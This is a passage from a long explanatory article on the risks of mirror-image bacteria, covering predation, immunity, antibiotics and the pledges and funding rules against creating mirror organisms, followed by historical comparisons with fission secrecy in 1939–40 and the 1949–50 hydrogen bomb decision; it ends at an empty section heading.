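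The reply is convincing about animals but less complete about microbes, which breed much faster and have far more varied diets. The quoted passage covers only animals and protists, a varied group of single-celled organisms that includes many of the predators of bacteria. Some microbe might well evolve to live on the remains of mirror cells long before any animal did. Another commenter pointed out that even if ordinary life eventually adapted, the damage in the meantime could be catastrophic, which matters more for policy. Both sides are inferring from known biochemistry, since no mirror cell exists to test.

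A predator can also kill a bacterium without getting any nourishment from it. The sceptical slides published by the National Academies make this point about protists. Some protists follow handed chemical signals to their prey, but many others seem to take in almost anything of the right size. Ciliates, for example, sweep food into a funnel without sorting it. Protists also have enzymes that attack bacterial cell walls, which naturally contain both left- and right-handed amino acids.

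If indiscriminate feeders killed the mirror bacteria they swallowed, rather than releasing them unharmed, mirror bacteria would die more often than the 2024 group expects, which would directly weaken the case that they would spread. The technical report itself says, in a passage on the slides, that biologists have not worked out how any protist tracks, recognises, engulfs and kills its prey. Predation might also decline over the longer term. A predator that fills itself with food it can't digest will starve, so evolution would favour predators that avoid mirror bacteria.

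### Would an immune system notice?

The worry, as the immunologist Timothy Hand came to see, is that the body could probably make antibodies that fit a mirror bacterium but might never get the signal to do so. A commenter on *Biological risk from the mirror world*, another LessWrong post, explained that many of the steps leading to antibodies depend on handedness. Popular accounts sometimes get this roughly backwards. BBC Science Focus reported a fear that the immune system could detect and attack a mirror bacterium, but that antibodies wouldn't work against it.

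An immune response begins with sensors that recognise molecules typical of microbes. According to AAI, almost all the microbial molecules that human sensors are known to detect are handed. Later, immune cells cut up an invader's proteins and show the pieces to T cells, which help the body make strong and lasting antibodies. In their 2024 article, Adamala and colleagues cited experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies. Drug developers have noticed a similar effect and consider it an advantage. Michael Kay, the biochemist who works on mirror-image medicines, said that short mirror proteins can provoke very little immune response, according to AAI's *Mirror image biomolecules*.

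These experiments used isolated molecules, and the group acknowledged that extending the results to a whole bacterium is an inference. Some immune defences depend less on handedness than others and might still respond. The group also could not say whether the immune cells that swallow bacteria could engulf and kill mirror ones.

Several scientists think the 2024 article overstated the danger. Andrew Ellington, as the last section described, ranks mirror life far down a long list of possible harms. David Perrin, a synthetic chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the group's long technical report was more reasoned than its short article in *Science*, which he thought gave readers an inflated idea of the threat. Perrin and, separately, Derda and colleagues set out their objections in letters to the journal. In a *Nature* article, Zhu (2025) cited both letters as evidence that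 scientists hold "divergent views".

The immune system might recognize mirror bacteria more easily than the protein experiments suggest, because of the sugars on their surface. Chains of linked sugars, called glycans, cover the surface of many cells, and some immune proteins in plants and mammals work by binding to them. According to an abstract from the Australian Peptide Conference (2025), some sugars occur in nature in both mirror-image forms, so the split is less strict than it is for amino acids. The researchers compared the shapes of glycans and found hints that the mirror image of one can share a feature with a different, ordinary one. An immune protein that normally binds the ordinary glycan might therefore also bind the mirror one. But the researchers say that mirror glycans "may" bind and that this kind of recognition is poorly understood. A protein that binds a mirror glycan would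 also still have to trigger a useful response.

There is firmer evidence that bodies can make antibodies against mirror-image material. One natural disease-causing bacterium has a capsule made of a mirror-image amino acid. Imperiale and Casadevall describe an experiment in which mice given a vaccine based on this capsule made antibodies, which helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. They conclude that the mammalian immune system is "not completely defenseless". But they think the response to a mirror bacterium would probably have to work without T cells, because the body can't cut up its proteins, and that relying on such a response to survive is "likely not ideal".

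Kleinman and colleagues have since tested short mirror-image proteins directly, in *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*. Mice made strong antibody responses when the researchers attached the mirror proteins to an ordinary carrier protein and added an ingredient that stimulates the immune system. This result is encouraging for vaccine development, but it is less informative about infection in an unvaccinated person, because a mirror bacterium's proteins would not be attached to an ordinary carrier.

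The journal *eLife* published the study alongside its reviews. Its editors judged the main observations solid but thought the researchers had concluded too much from them. One reviewer noted that the researchers had shown only that the antibodies stick to their target, not that they help destroy bacteria. The samples also contained traces of bacterial toxin, which could have strengthened the response. Another reviewer observed that without the additions, neither the mirror proteins nor the ordinary ones produced a measurable response. So that part of the experiment can't show that the immune system ignores the mirror proteins because they are mirror images. It may ignore very small proteins of either kind when they are on their own.

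Pla-Mauri and colleagues studied this question using a model of infected tissue. They used published measurements in mice to estimate how many macrophages (immune cells that live in the body's tissues and swallow bacteria) there are, how long they live and how quickly they swallow an ordinary bacterium. In the model, macrophages could become almost a hundred times worse at swallowing bacteria and still clear a small number of invaders.

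The useful question is therefore how much worse the immune system would do against mirror bacteria, rather than whether it would detect them, because a moderate handicap would not be enough to let an infection take hold. But the calculation takes its swallowing speed from a 1979 study of ordinary bacteria in laboratory dishes, and it applies only when few bacteria get in. Nobody knows how large the handicap would be for mirror bacteria, and it could be very large if macrophages failed to recognise them.

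Researchers could narrow this down without making a mirror bacterium. They could offer immune cells harmless objects coated with either mirror or ordinary molecules and compare how many of each the cells swallow. Fady called for roughly this kind of laboratory test of immune detection.

Like Szostak at first, one of the *eLife* reviewers doubted that a mirror bacterium would have the equipment to cause disease, and added that neither the bacterium nor its host would be adapted to the other. The 2024 group answers that a bacterium can kill by sheer numbers if nothing stops it from multiplying. So the objection about equipment holds only if the immune system works at least moderately well, or if the bacterium finds too little food in the body.

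### Would antibiotics work?

Perrin complained that the group had neglected the many drugs available, and researchers have since tested this objection more directly than any other. Kleinman and colleagues reasoned, as in the feeding experiment, that an ordinary antibiotic should act on a mirror bacterium exactly as a mirror-image antibiotic acts on an ordinary bacterium. The second case can be tested safely today, so they made mirror-image versions of four approved antibiotics and tried them on ordinary bacteria. The mirror-image drugs had little or no effect, which suggests that the ordinary versions would do little against mirror bacteria.

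One of the *eLife* reviewers accepted this as a reasonable stand-in but wrote that the conclusion "remains an inference". The inference is strong for the four drugs, because the two tests are almost exactly symmetrical, but weaker for antibiotics in general. The same reviewer pointed out that some antimicrobial substances work equally well in either form, or even better in mirror form, so reversing the handedness cannot disable every drug. The reviewer also wanted better proof that the samples were pure, because a trace of the ordinary drug could account for a small remaining effect. In that case, the true effect of the mirror drug would be even smaller.

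The symmetry also means that the mirror image of a working antibiotic should kill mirror bacteria as well as the original kills ordinary ones. Kleinman and colleagues gave mice single doses of their four mirror-image drugs and thought the results justified developing the drugs further. One reviewer called the safety tests limited. The researchers watched only a few mice for a short time and had no data on how the body processes the drugs.

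In September 2026, Fady and Ciccone used computer simulations to test five antibiotics against mirror images of four bacterial proteins (*Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets*). They made each mirror image by reversing every coordinate in the protein's known three-dimensional structure. Then they placed the drug where it normally binds and simulated the movement of the atoms to see whether it would stay there. Before trying new drugs, they repeated an earlier group's simulation of a single antibiotic to check that their method gave the same answer.

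Most of the drugs did not bind properly to the mirror proteins. One drug at first fitted the mirror protein as well as the ordinary one, but once the simulation let the atoms move, it drifted away from the part of the protein it has to react with. A researcher who checked only the initial fit would have expected the drug to work. In some runs it also made the mirror protein unstable, which might disable the protein in another way, so a drug that doesn't bind as usual might still be useful.

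Fady and Ciccone say that their work is entirely computational and that weaker binding may "plausibly" mean a weaker drug. Each simulation covered at least 100 billionths of a second, while an antibiotic works over hours, and they ran some simulations only twice. Five drugs are a small sample for a conclusion about antibiotics in general. But their result agrees with the experiments by Kleinman and colleagues, who used a completely different method. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that doctors could rely on the drugs they already have.

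This answers only part of Perrin's objection, because a few existing drugs might still work and chemists could make others. But nobody can medicate whole ecosystems, as the 2024 group noted, so the risk to the wider environment depends almost entirely on the earlier questions about food, predators and death rates.

The sceptical slides published by the National Academies conclude that the probability of a catastrophe is hard to assess on present evidence but "likely much lower" than the 2024 group has argued. Their author wants much more research before anyone considers a moratorium. Imperiale and Casadevall also think the immune system could offer some protection and are open to the idea that mirror life already exists, but they reach a different conclusion about what to do. They apply three tests they first devised for risky experiments on viruses and other germs: whether the work is needed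 to protect people from a serious threat, whether suitable experts have assessed it, and whether its risks can be kept low. Most mirror molecules pass. Mirror organisms fail the first test because there are safer ways to make the useful molecules, and the third because a sealed laboratory is poorly suited to large-scale production and even a remote chance of escape matters when the result could be catastrophic.

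## Who has agreed not to make mirror life, and where is the line?

Scientists who disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be can still agree that nobody should make them, because chemists can produce the useful molecules more safely in other ways. Since February 2025, researchers, charities, international bodies and the US government have put some version of this view in writing. Most of these commitments bind nobody outside the organisation that made them, and the organisations and researchers involved have not settled which steps towards a mirror organism should also be off limits.

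### What the pledges commit people to

The first pledge came out of a February 2025 conference at Asilomar, where biologists had met 50 years earlier to discuss DNA-splicing. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined the scientists behind the 2024 warning in signing an entreaty, as two of those scientists reported in Think Global Health. They agreed that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The signatories spoke only for themselves and face no penalty if they change their minds.

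The Asilomar condition is a little stricter than the one in the 2024 article, which left room for mirror bacteria if compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. A mirror bacterium that threatened only a few crops might meet the 2024 condition but not the Asilomar one.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to Ireland. The committee can only advise, so others would have to put the moratorium into effect. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland in early 2026 he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not done so.

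Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, known as Track II talks, also led to a joint statement in February 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. The two organizations called for national and international frameworks against the risks of mirror life and reaffirmed "the shared view that such organisms should never be created". Unlike the entreaty, their statement has no "unless". It commits neither government to anything, but it makes it harder to argue that restraint in one country would just let the other take the lead.

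International bodies have mostly called for rules without proposing any. On 9 March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published a brief calling for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. According to the United Nations University's summary, the board suggested setting up a dedicated global forum to define red lines and strengthen monitoring, rather than defining the lines itself. A month earlier, the World Health Organization had said in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that it saw few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, and had pointed governments to its existing guidance on risky biology.

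Some of this agreement comes from people who had no part in the original warning. In 2025 the German Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary by Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025). Relman is one of the 38, so he is not a neutral reporter. Still, support from a national safety committee is more useful than support from another conference organised by the people who raised the alarm.

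In its statement on the 2024 article, the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), where John Glass builds synthetic cells, also recommends preventing mirror bacteria "absent compelling evidence to the contrary". It recommends more oversight of enabling technologies and raw materials as well, which few of the other pledges cover. That oversight might apply to JCVI's own methods.

### Rules attached to money

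The strictest funding rule so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which took its final form on 20 July. It bars federal agencies from paying for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means making a biological agent more harmful. A footnote puts the creation of mirror organisms in that category, even though it would not involve enhancing an existing germ. A project like the one the National Science Foundation funded in 2019, to build mirror cells, could not get federal money today.

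Scientists who apply for federal grants must now state in writing whether their proposal falls into the banned category. If work already under way might fall into it, they must stop immediately and report the work within 24 hours. Scientists who break the rules, and their institutions, can lose their current funding and up to five years of future funding. Universities that take federal money for the life sciences must also tell the government each year about any such research they run with private money.

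The policy would not cover a laboratory that has no federal grants and is funded by a rich donor. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, warns against reading the policy as a ban on privately funded work, and the officials who drafted it acknowledge that stopping such work would take further legislation.

The policy may also cover some precursor research. It has a second category for work that could lead to one of the banned outcomes. Agencies can fund such work only after an independent body has reviewed it. But the category includes only research "with a biological agent", and reviewers would have to decide whether a mirror-image molecule in a test tube counts as one. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign person, institution or country on a list of concern. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up the committees that will make the first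 judgments, so nobody knows yet how broadly they will interpret the rule.

Private American funders moved earlier. In November 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy published a statement titled *Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms*. The Sloan Foundation, which helped pay for the dialogues about mirror bacteria, also refuses to fund their creation, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*. Ireland adds that some American funders want the synthetic biology they support to avoid enabling mirror life, which would cover precursor research too. The funders give up very little by refusing while nobody seems to be applying. Their refusals could matter more in fifteen years, if the foundations keep the same policies.

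UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science, asks researchers to manage the risks of work towards mirror organisms but does not ask them to avoid it. Its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last updated in June 2026, lists such work as an example of research that someone could misuse, alongside gene drives and fully synthetic microbes that can reproduce. Declaring such a risk does not harm an applicant's chances, and UKRI "will fund research as long as it has appropriate risk mitigations in place".

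Applicants to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) have to show that the expected benefits significantly outweigh the risks. A proposal to build a mirror bacterium would probably fail that test if the reviewers shared the World Health Organization's low opinion of the benefits. But UKRI has not promised to reject such a proposal, and the decision would fall to whichever committee received it. This position is weaker than the American one, and less useful as a precedent for other countries considering their own rules.

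The medical charity Wellcome takes a similar approach. Its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* requires researchers to assess the risks of each project, consider safer methods and justify riskier ones. Wellcome applies this to "mirror molecules" and then, in brackets, to "Mirror Life" organisms, as if the two were the same. Its policy therefore covers much more precursor research than most policies do, perhaps by accident.

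British experts had tried to prevent this confusion at a roundtable in January 2025, where they asked for a clear distinction between mirror components, such as single proteins, and any biological unit that can copy itself. They feared that a ban on everything called mirror life could end useful work on medicines and new materials. The UK government (2025) published a note of the discussion, though not as its own policy.

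The table sets out the main commitments and recommendations.

| Who | Position | Binding? | Precursor research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar signatories, February 2025 | Nobody should create mirror life unless research shows no severe risk | No | No |
| UNESCO's bioethics committee | Precautionary global moratorium | No | Scope not settled |
| Renaissance Philanthropy, November 2025 | No money for work towards mirror organisms | Only on its own grants | Not clearly |
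| Sloan Foundation | No money for creating mirror organisms | Only on its own grants | Not clearly |
| NTI and its Chinese partner, February 2026 | Nobody should ever create mirror organisms | No | No |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board, March 2026 | International guardrails and agreed red lines | No | Left to a future forum |
| UKRI, June 2026 | Assess and manage the risk | On grant holders, but no ban | Partly |
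| Wellcome | Assess and manage the risk | On grant holders, but no ban | Yes, including mirror molecules |
| US government, July 2026 | No federal money for creating mirror organisms | On federal funding | Possibly, after outside review |

### Is anyone still trying to make mirror bacteria?

Two of the scientists who issued the 2024 warning wrote in Think Global Health in the first half of 2025 that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at making mirror life had stopped. They said they knew of no scientist who still had it even as a long-term goal. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus reported that no research group was known to be working on mirror organisms.

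This is plausible. The field is small, academic scientists usually want to publish, and several of those who most wanted to make a mirror cell now argue against making one. But the claim is based on what a well-connected group has heard, so it would not cover a secret programme or a scientist who had learned to describe the goal differently. Later reports may rest on the same few people's knowledge, in which case they add little support for the claim.

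The claim that nobody is pursuing mirror bacteria is also only about aims, so it can be true even if other research brings them closer every year. Ireland notes that while funders and scientists scaled back or abandoned the mirror-cell projects, chemists kept making ever larger mirror-image molecules, mainly in the hope of better drugs. Other biologists are still trying to assemble an ordinary cell from non-living parts. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that these kinds of research could open the way to mirror life without anyone intending it. The UN's advisers expect continued progress to make an attempt cheaper, so more people could try.

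### Where the line might fall

Fady wants to begin with the easiest rule, a global moratorium on research explicitly meant to make progress towards mirror cells. He calls the wording "completely uncontroversial as a starting point" and would leave the harder boundaries to a series of international conferences. It is uncontroversial largely because nobody would have to give up current work. The moratorium would mainly serve to confirm publicly that nobody is working on mirror cells or funding them, and to give a funder or university something to cite if a proposal did turn up. It would not affect scientists who came close to making a mirror organism while pursuing another goal.

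The mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins, is the main candidate for what a rule would forbid scientists to make. Kate Adamala would stop before making one. Ting Zhu defends it as a way to produce medicines, and considers molecular work separate from mirror life. The World Health Organization notes that some scientists consider the mirror ribosome a red line, but does not take a side.

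Part of the disagreement is about what a mirror ribosome is for. Its defenders expect it to simplify the manufacture of mirror-image proteins, which could be done without living cells. Its opponents answer that it would bring mirror life closer for little benefit. The benefit depends on how well chemists can make these proteins without it. JCVI thinks current chemical methods can meet any medical need for mirror proteins, and the World Health Organization says more cautiously that advances in those methods could provide enough. Both were arguing that mirror *bacteria* aren't needed to make drugs, but if they are right, their argument also weakens the case for the ribosome. But if some valuable drug turns out to be too large or too expensive to make by chemistry alone, giving up the ribosome would leave patients worse off.

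Scientists also disagree about how much work would remain after someone made a mirror ribosome. Some regard it as a useful tool that is nowhere near a functioning cell. They may be right, but their view depends on how quickly others will solve the remaining problems, which biologists cannot predict with much confidence when nobody has yet built even an ordinary cell from scratch.

Fady would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but he told Ireland that he could accept one if nobody ever put it into an organism or a synthetic cell. This would keep the possible benefit, but once one laboratory has shown that a mirror ribosome works, others can try to make their own without accepting his condition.

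Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, gives a general argument for drawing the line well short of a mirror organism. He co-founded SynX Therapeutics, a company that explores mirror proteins, so a line in the wrong place could damage his business. He told BBC Science Focus that regulators should not draw a line "just before the final bad outcome", because then even a small overstep puts the world at risk. Speed limits near schools are low for the same reason, so that a driver who goes slightly over one can usually still stop.

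Oehm thinks mirror biology is an easier case than most technologies, where the same thing is often both very useful and very dangerous. Mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse, so a boundary between them should be able to protect most of the useful work and still leave a margin. He also thinks scientists have to choose the boundary soon. "Some of the key potential lines are being eroded right now," he said, and if they wait too long the research will already have been done. He accepts that they might decide they can do without some of those lines, but wants them to discuss it first.

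This is a good argument for having a margin, but it doesn't establish how wide the margin should be. The 2024 article did not settle that either. Two of its authors wrote in Think Global Health that science would probably need some restrictions on making complete mirror genomes or complete sets of mirror proteins, but that it was unclear what the rules could be or how anyone would enforce them. Such restrictions would not by themselves rule out a mirror ribosome, so Adamala's preference is more cautious.

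If the ribosome's benefits are as modest as JCVI's statement implies, the cautious line looks better for now. Scientists can relax it later if the danger proves smaller than they feared or the drugs prove harder to make without a mirror ribosome, but they can't take the method back once it is public. The case against the ribosome is still much weaker than the case against the organism, and waiting for agreement on the ribosome could delay a moratorium on the organism, which they already agree should not be made.

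### Beyond self-restraint

Sana Zakaria, who leads research on emerging technology at RAND Europe, found that scientists and officials tend to favour self-regulation at first. Her colleagues then took them through imagined futures, one in which the tools of synthetic biology spread throughout society and another in which political tension drives a country to develop a new biological weapon. "Their reaction is very different," she told Ireland, and many concluded that current instruments would not be enough.

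Exercises like this are designed to make people worry, so a change of mind at the end of one is only modest evidence. The reasoning behind the change is stronger evidence. A voluntary halt works on people who care what their colleagues think, and the futures RAND described are mostly about people who don't. An article in Think Global Health, whose writers had every reason to be proud of what scientists had done voluntarily, also said that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and called for durable policy before the technology arrives. Fady and Zakaria both think scientists could do more to prevent others from reaching the major milestones or continuing in secret.

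Zakaria also complains that many of the people she deals with say it is too early for rules. She asks them how they would know when it no longer was. She wants someone to decide in advance which signs to look for and who is responsible for watching for them. This seems a fair demand, since otherwise people could keep putting off rules until after they were needed.

The drug and biotechnology industries worry that rules will stifle new treatments. University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) gives a counterexample from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Biogen chose to build its pilot plant because the local biotechnology rules were consistent, transparent and enforceable. This one case suggests that companies can mind uncertainty about the rules more than the rules themselves, though it doesn't show that regulation is generally good for business. Companies that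 make mirror molecules face such uncertainty now, because they can't tell where the limit will be.

One proposal is to ban mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention, which has outlawed biological weapons since the 1970s, so that governments don't have to negotiate a new treaty. But laws in this area usually depend on purpose. Britain's Biological Weapons Act of 1974, for example, prohibits biological agents of a type and quantity that have no peaceful justification. A law like that would already cover a terrorist who made mirror bacteria, but a scientist who made them out of curiosity could claim a peaceful purpose. A useful ban would therefore have to cover mirror organisms made for any purpose. Even that would not stop every state, since the Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme after the convention came into force.

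Another proposal would limit what companies that make DNA to order may sell. BBC Science Focus describes a version that would keep mirror DNA with a few genes legal but ban a whole mirror genome or a large part of one. Suppliers could apply this rule by checking the order itself, without guessing the customer's motives, and most drug research could continue. The rule would not bind laboratories that made their own material, and it would need to apply in every country with capable suppliers, since customers can order from abroad. The joint American and Chinese statement calls for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, which would provide a way to enforce such a rule, although its signatories wanted the screening for biological risks in general.

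As of July 2026, both ideas were still proposals. Glass has called for laws against creating mirror organisms in a Financial Times article, but none of the commitments so far is a statute. The American policy comes closest, but it covers only federal funding. The UK government has gone no further than listing advances in mirror biology among the longer-term risks in its *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*, which covers the year to July 2026.

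The organisers of the international dialogues planned to continue the debate at the National University of Singapore in autumn 2026. No results seem to be public yet. The report of the previous large conference, held in Paris in June 2025, came out within three months.

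## What happened when physicists tried to hold back nuclear weapons?

The pledges on mirror life are untested, because nobody can yet break them. Physicists twice tried to hold back nuclear weapons before anyone could build them, and historians know how both attempts turned out. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, asked colleagues not to publish their results on nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, but not to stop the research. In 1949 a committee of scientists advised the US government not to develop the hydrogen bomb.

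### Szilard's plan for secrecy

Szilard had worried about nuclear energy for years before fission was discovered. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented his early ideas for a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in a few countries. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists correctly thought that the chain reaction he then had in mind would not work, and they suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

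Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939. He took his concern about a chain reaction to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi thought this meant playing down a chain reaction that would probably never happen, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and preparing for it.

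On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed to hold back their results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible.

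The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to withhold them. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

Szilard's friends then asked everyone else they could think of to join the effort. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr, visiting from Denmark, doubted that secrecy would work but went along with it. A group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals to prove who had been first, but editors would delay printing them while the cooperating laboratories exchanged manuscripts.

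Joliot-Curie's group answered in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported on the Washington group's work. Szilard replied that those results were harmless and that the group had since agreed to cooperate. Joliot-Curie still chose to publish.

The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes Joliot-Curie's refusal to a single published letter, but Weart found several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. His group doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees who were marginal figures at the Columbia laboratory. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

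Only the Columbia group was doing an experiment similar to the French one, although the French believed that laboratories everywhere were racing towards the same result. An agreement between the two laboratories might therefore have kept that result secret. But each laboratory could decide for itself, and one refusal ended the plan. George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist whom Fermi and Szilard had asked to settle their disagreement, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the Americans published.

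Fermi, Bohr and the French all thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, so they saw little reason to give up normal scientific practice. Their doubts were reasonable for the kind of bomb physicists then imagined. But the French published a further result on 22 April, which persuaded scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

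### How American journals went quiet

*Leo Szilard*, a short history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, says self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot-Curie refused. That is true of 1939, but American physicists tried again in 1940 and were much more successful.

When war began in Europe that September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. Szilard asked a government committee to act and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had no reputation to rely on. In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

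Szilard had already withheld one of his own papers. He persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis that was already in proof, and a Princeton physicist to delay a paper that described a route to a bomb, though its author hadn't realised it. When Szilard asked Fermi to withhold a measurement that mattered for building a reactor, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had changed his mind by then, made the same request, and the measurement stayed secret.

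In June two physicists at Berkeley published a sensitive result without seeing its connection to fission weapons, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just become chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would pass sensitive papers to a small group of readers and publish them later, with their original dates and credit for the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the scheme covered all American fission research, although no government official was involved.

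Breit's plan resembled the one that had failed a year earlier, but German troops were now overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed such a plan.

Weart thinks the withheld measurement "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Later in 1940 German scientists mismeasured the same quantity and gave up on a material that would have worked in a reactor. Fermi's figure could have shown them their error. Whether they would then have built a bomb is much less certain. The secrecy kept knowledge from Germany but did not stop the United States from making the weapon Szilard had feared.

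Secrecy can also give a rival information. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram by mistake, and Szilard learned that it said "Joliot's experiments secret". He concluded that Joliot-Curie must be working on fission. He probably misunderstood the telegram, since those experiments had hardly begun, but he was right that the French were working on fission.

A pause in weapons tests can have the same effect. In August 1953 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, noticed that the Soviet Union had not tested a fission weapon for nearly two years. He warned President Eisenhower that the Soviets might be going straight to the hydrogen bomb (Galison and Bernstein, *In Any Light*, 1989). Within a week the Soviets announced that they had exploded one.

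### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

American physicists had discussed a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, since 1942. They expected it to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but did little work on it between 1947 and 1949. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Strauss, then one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort on the scale of the wartime bomb project. Lawrence and a Berkeley colleague, Luis Alvarez, told a senator that the Soviets might already be ahead. They had little evidence for this, and John Manley, a senior physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, admitted that Americans knew almost nothing about Soviet work.

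The commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, what to do. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired the committee. Eight of its nine members met in late October, and none would support a high-priority programme. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) questioned whether the Super would be cheaper than ordinary atomic bombs for the damage it did, and noted that only a full test could show whether a design worked. But it gave a determined effort a "better than even chance" of success within five years, so the members opposed the bomb even though they thought it could probably be built.

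Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that it had no natural limit on its size and might become "a weapon of genocide". They thought that building it would not deter the Soviets from developing their own, and that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets used one. They also thought that refusing to build it might set limits on war "by example".

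Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but whether they would give it up depended on other countries. They wanted the president to invite all nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and others would probably detect the test. Fermi later testified that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (reprinted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

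The committee's position was less settled than its language suggests. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He later said that Conant had persuaded him to change his mind. Galison and Bernstein point out that the members never explained why they now rejected the slow work on the Super that they had accepted since 1947. The majority wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced", but in the next sentence they opposed demonstrating one only until "the present climate of world opinion changes". At a 1954 hearing on whether he was a security risk, Oppenheimer said the opposition had not been permanent. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported that, under questioning, he conceded that the majority had opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort.

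### Why Truman went ahead

The commission told President Truman that the decision was his alone in a November memorandum sent by its chairman (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Three of the five commissioners advised against developing the bomb at that time. Henry Smyth, one of the three, argued that a decision to hold off would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. But all five accepted that the Soviets knew the basic ideas and could probably build the weapon about as quickly as the Americans. Gordon Dean, who disagreed with the majority, thought that giving it up could give the Soviets a monopoly. He wanted to approach them secretly about international controls first.

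In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss called it unwise to unilaterally renounce any weapon that an enemy could be expected to have. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, said it would be "intolerable" for only the Soviets to have the Super. Senator Brien McMahon attacked the moral argument by asking what difference it made whether one Super or 143 atomic bombs destroyed the same thousand square miles. The committee had no easy answer, because it was recommending more atomic bombs in the same report. Lee DuBridge, one of the six, replied that if the country's moral position was already bad, the country should not make it worse.

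Oppenheimer did not convince Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whose advice Truman trusted. According to a colleague, Acheson asked how setting an example could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm. Truman barred government scientists from discussing the hydrogen bomb in public, which kept most informed opponents out of the debate. On 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting, he approved the programme. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy.

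Officially, Truman had approved only an attempt to find out whether the bomb was possible. According to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategy review from that spring, the advice he acted on had raised the question of whether even this attempt would prejudge later decisions. It soon did. The day after his announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviets. On 10 March he secretly approved preparations for producing the bomb, before anyone knew how to make one work.

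### What changed when the bomb looked possible

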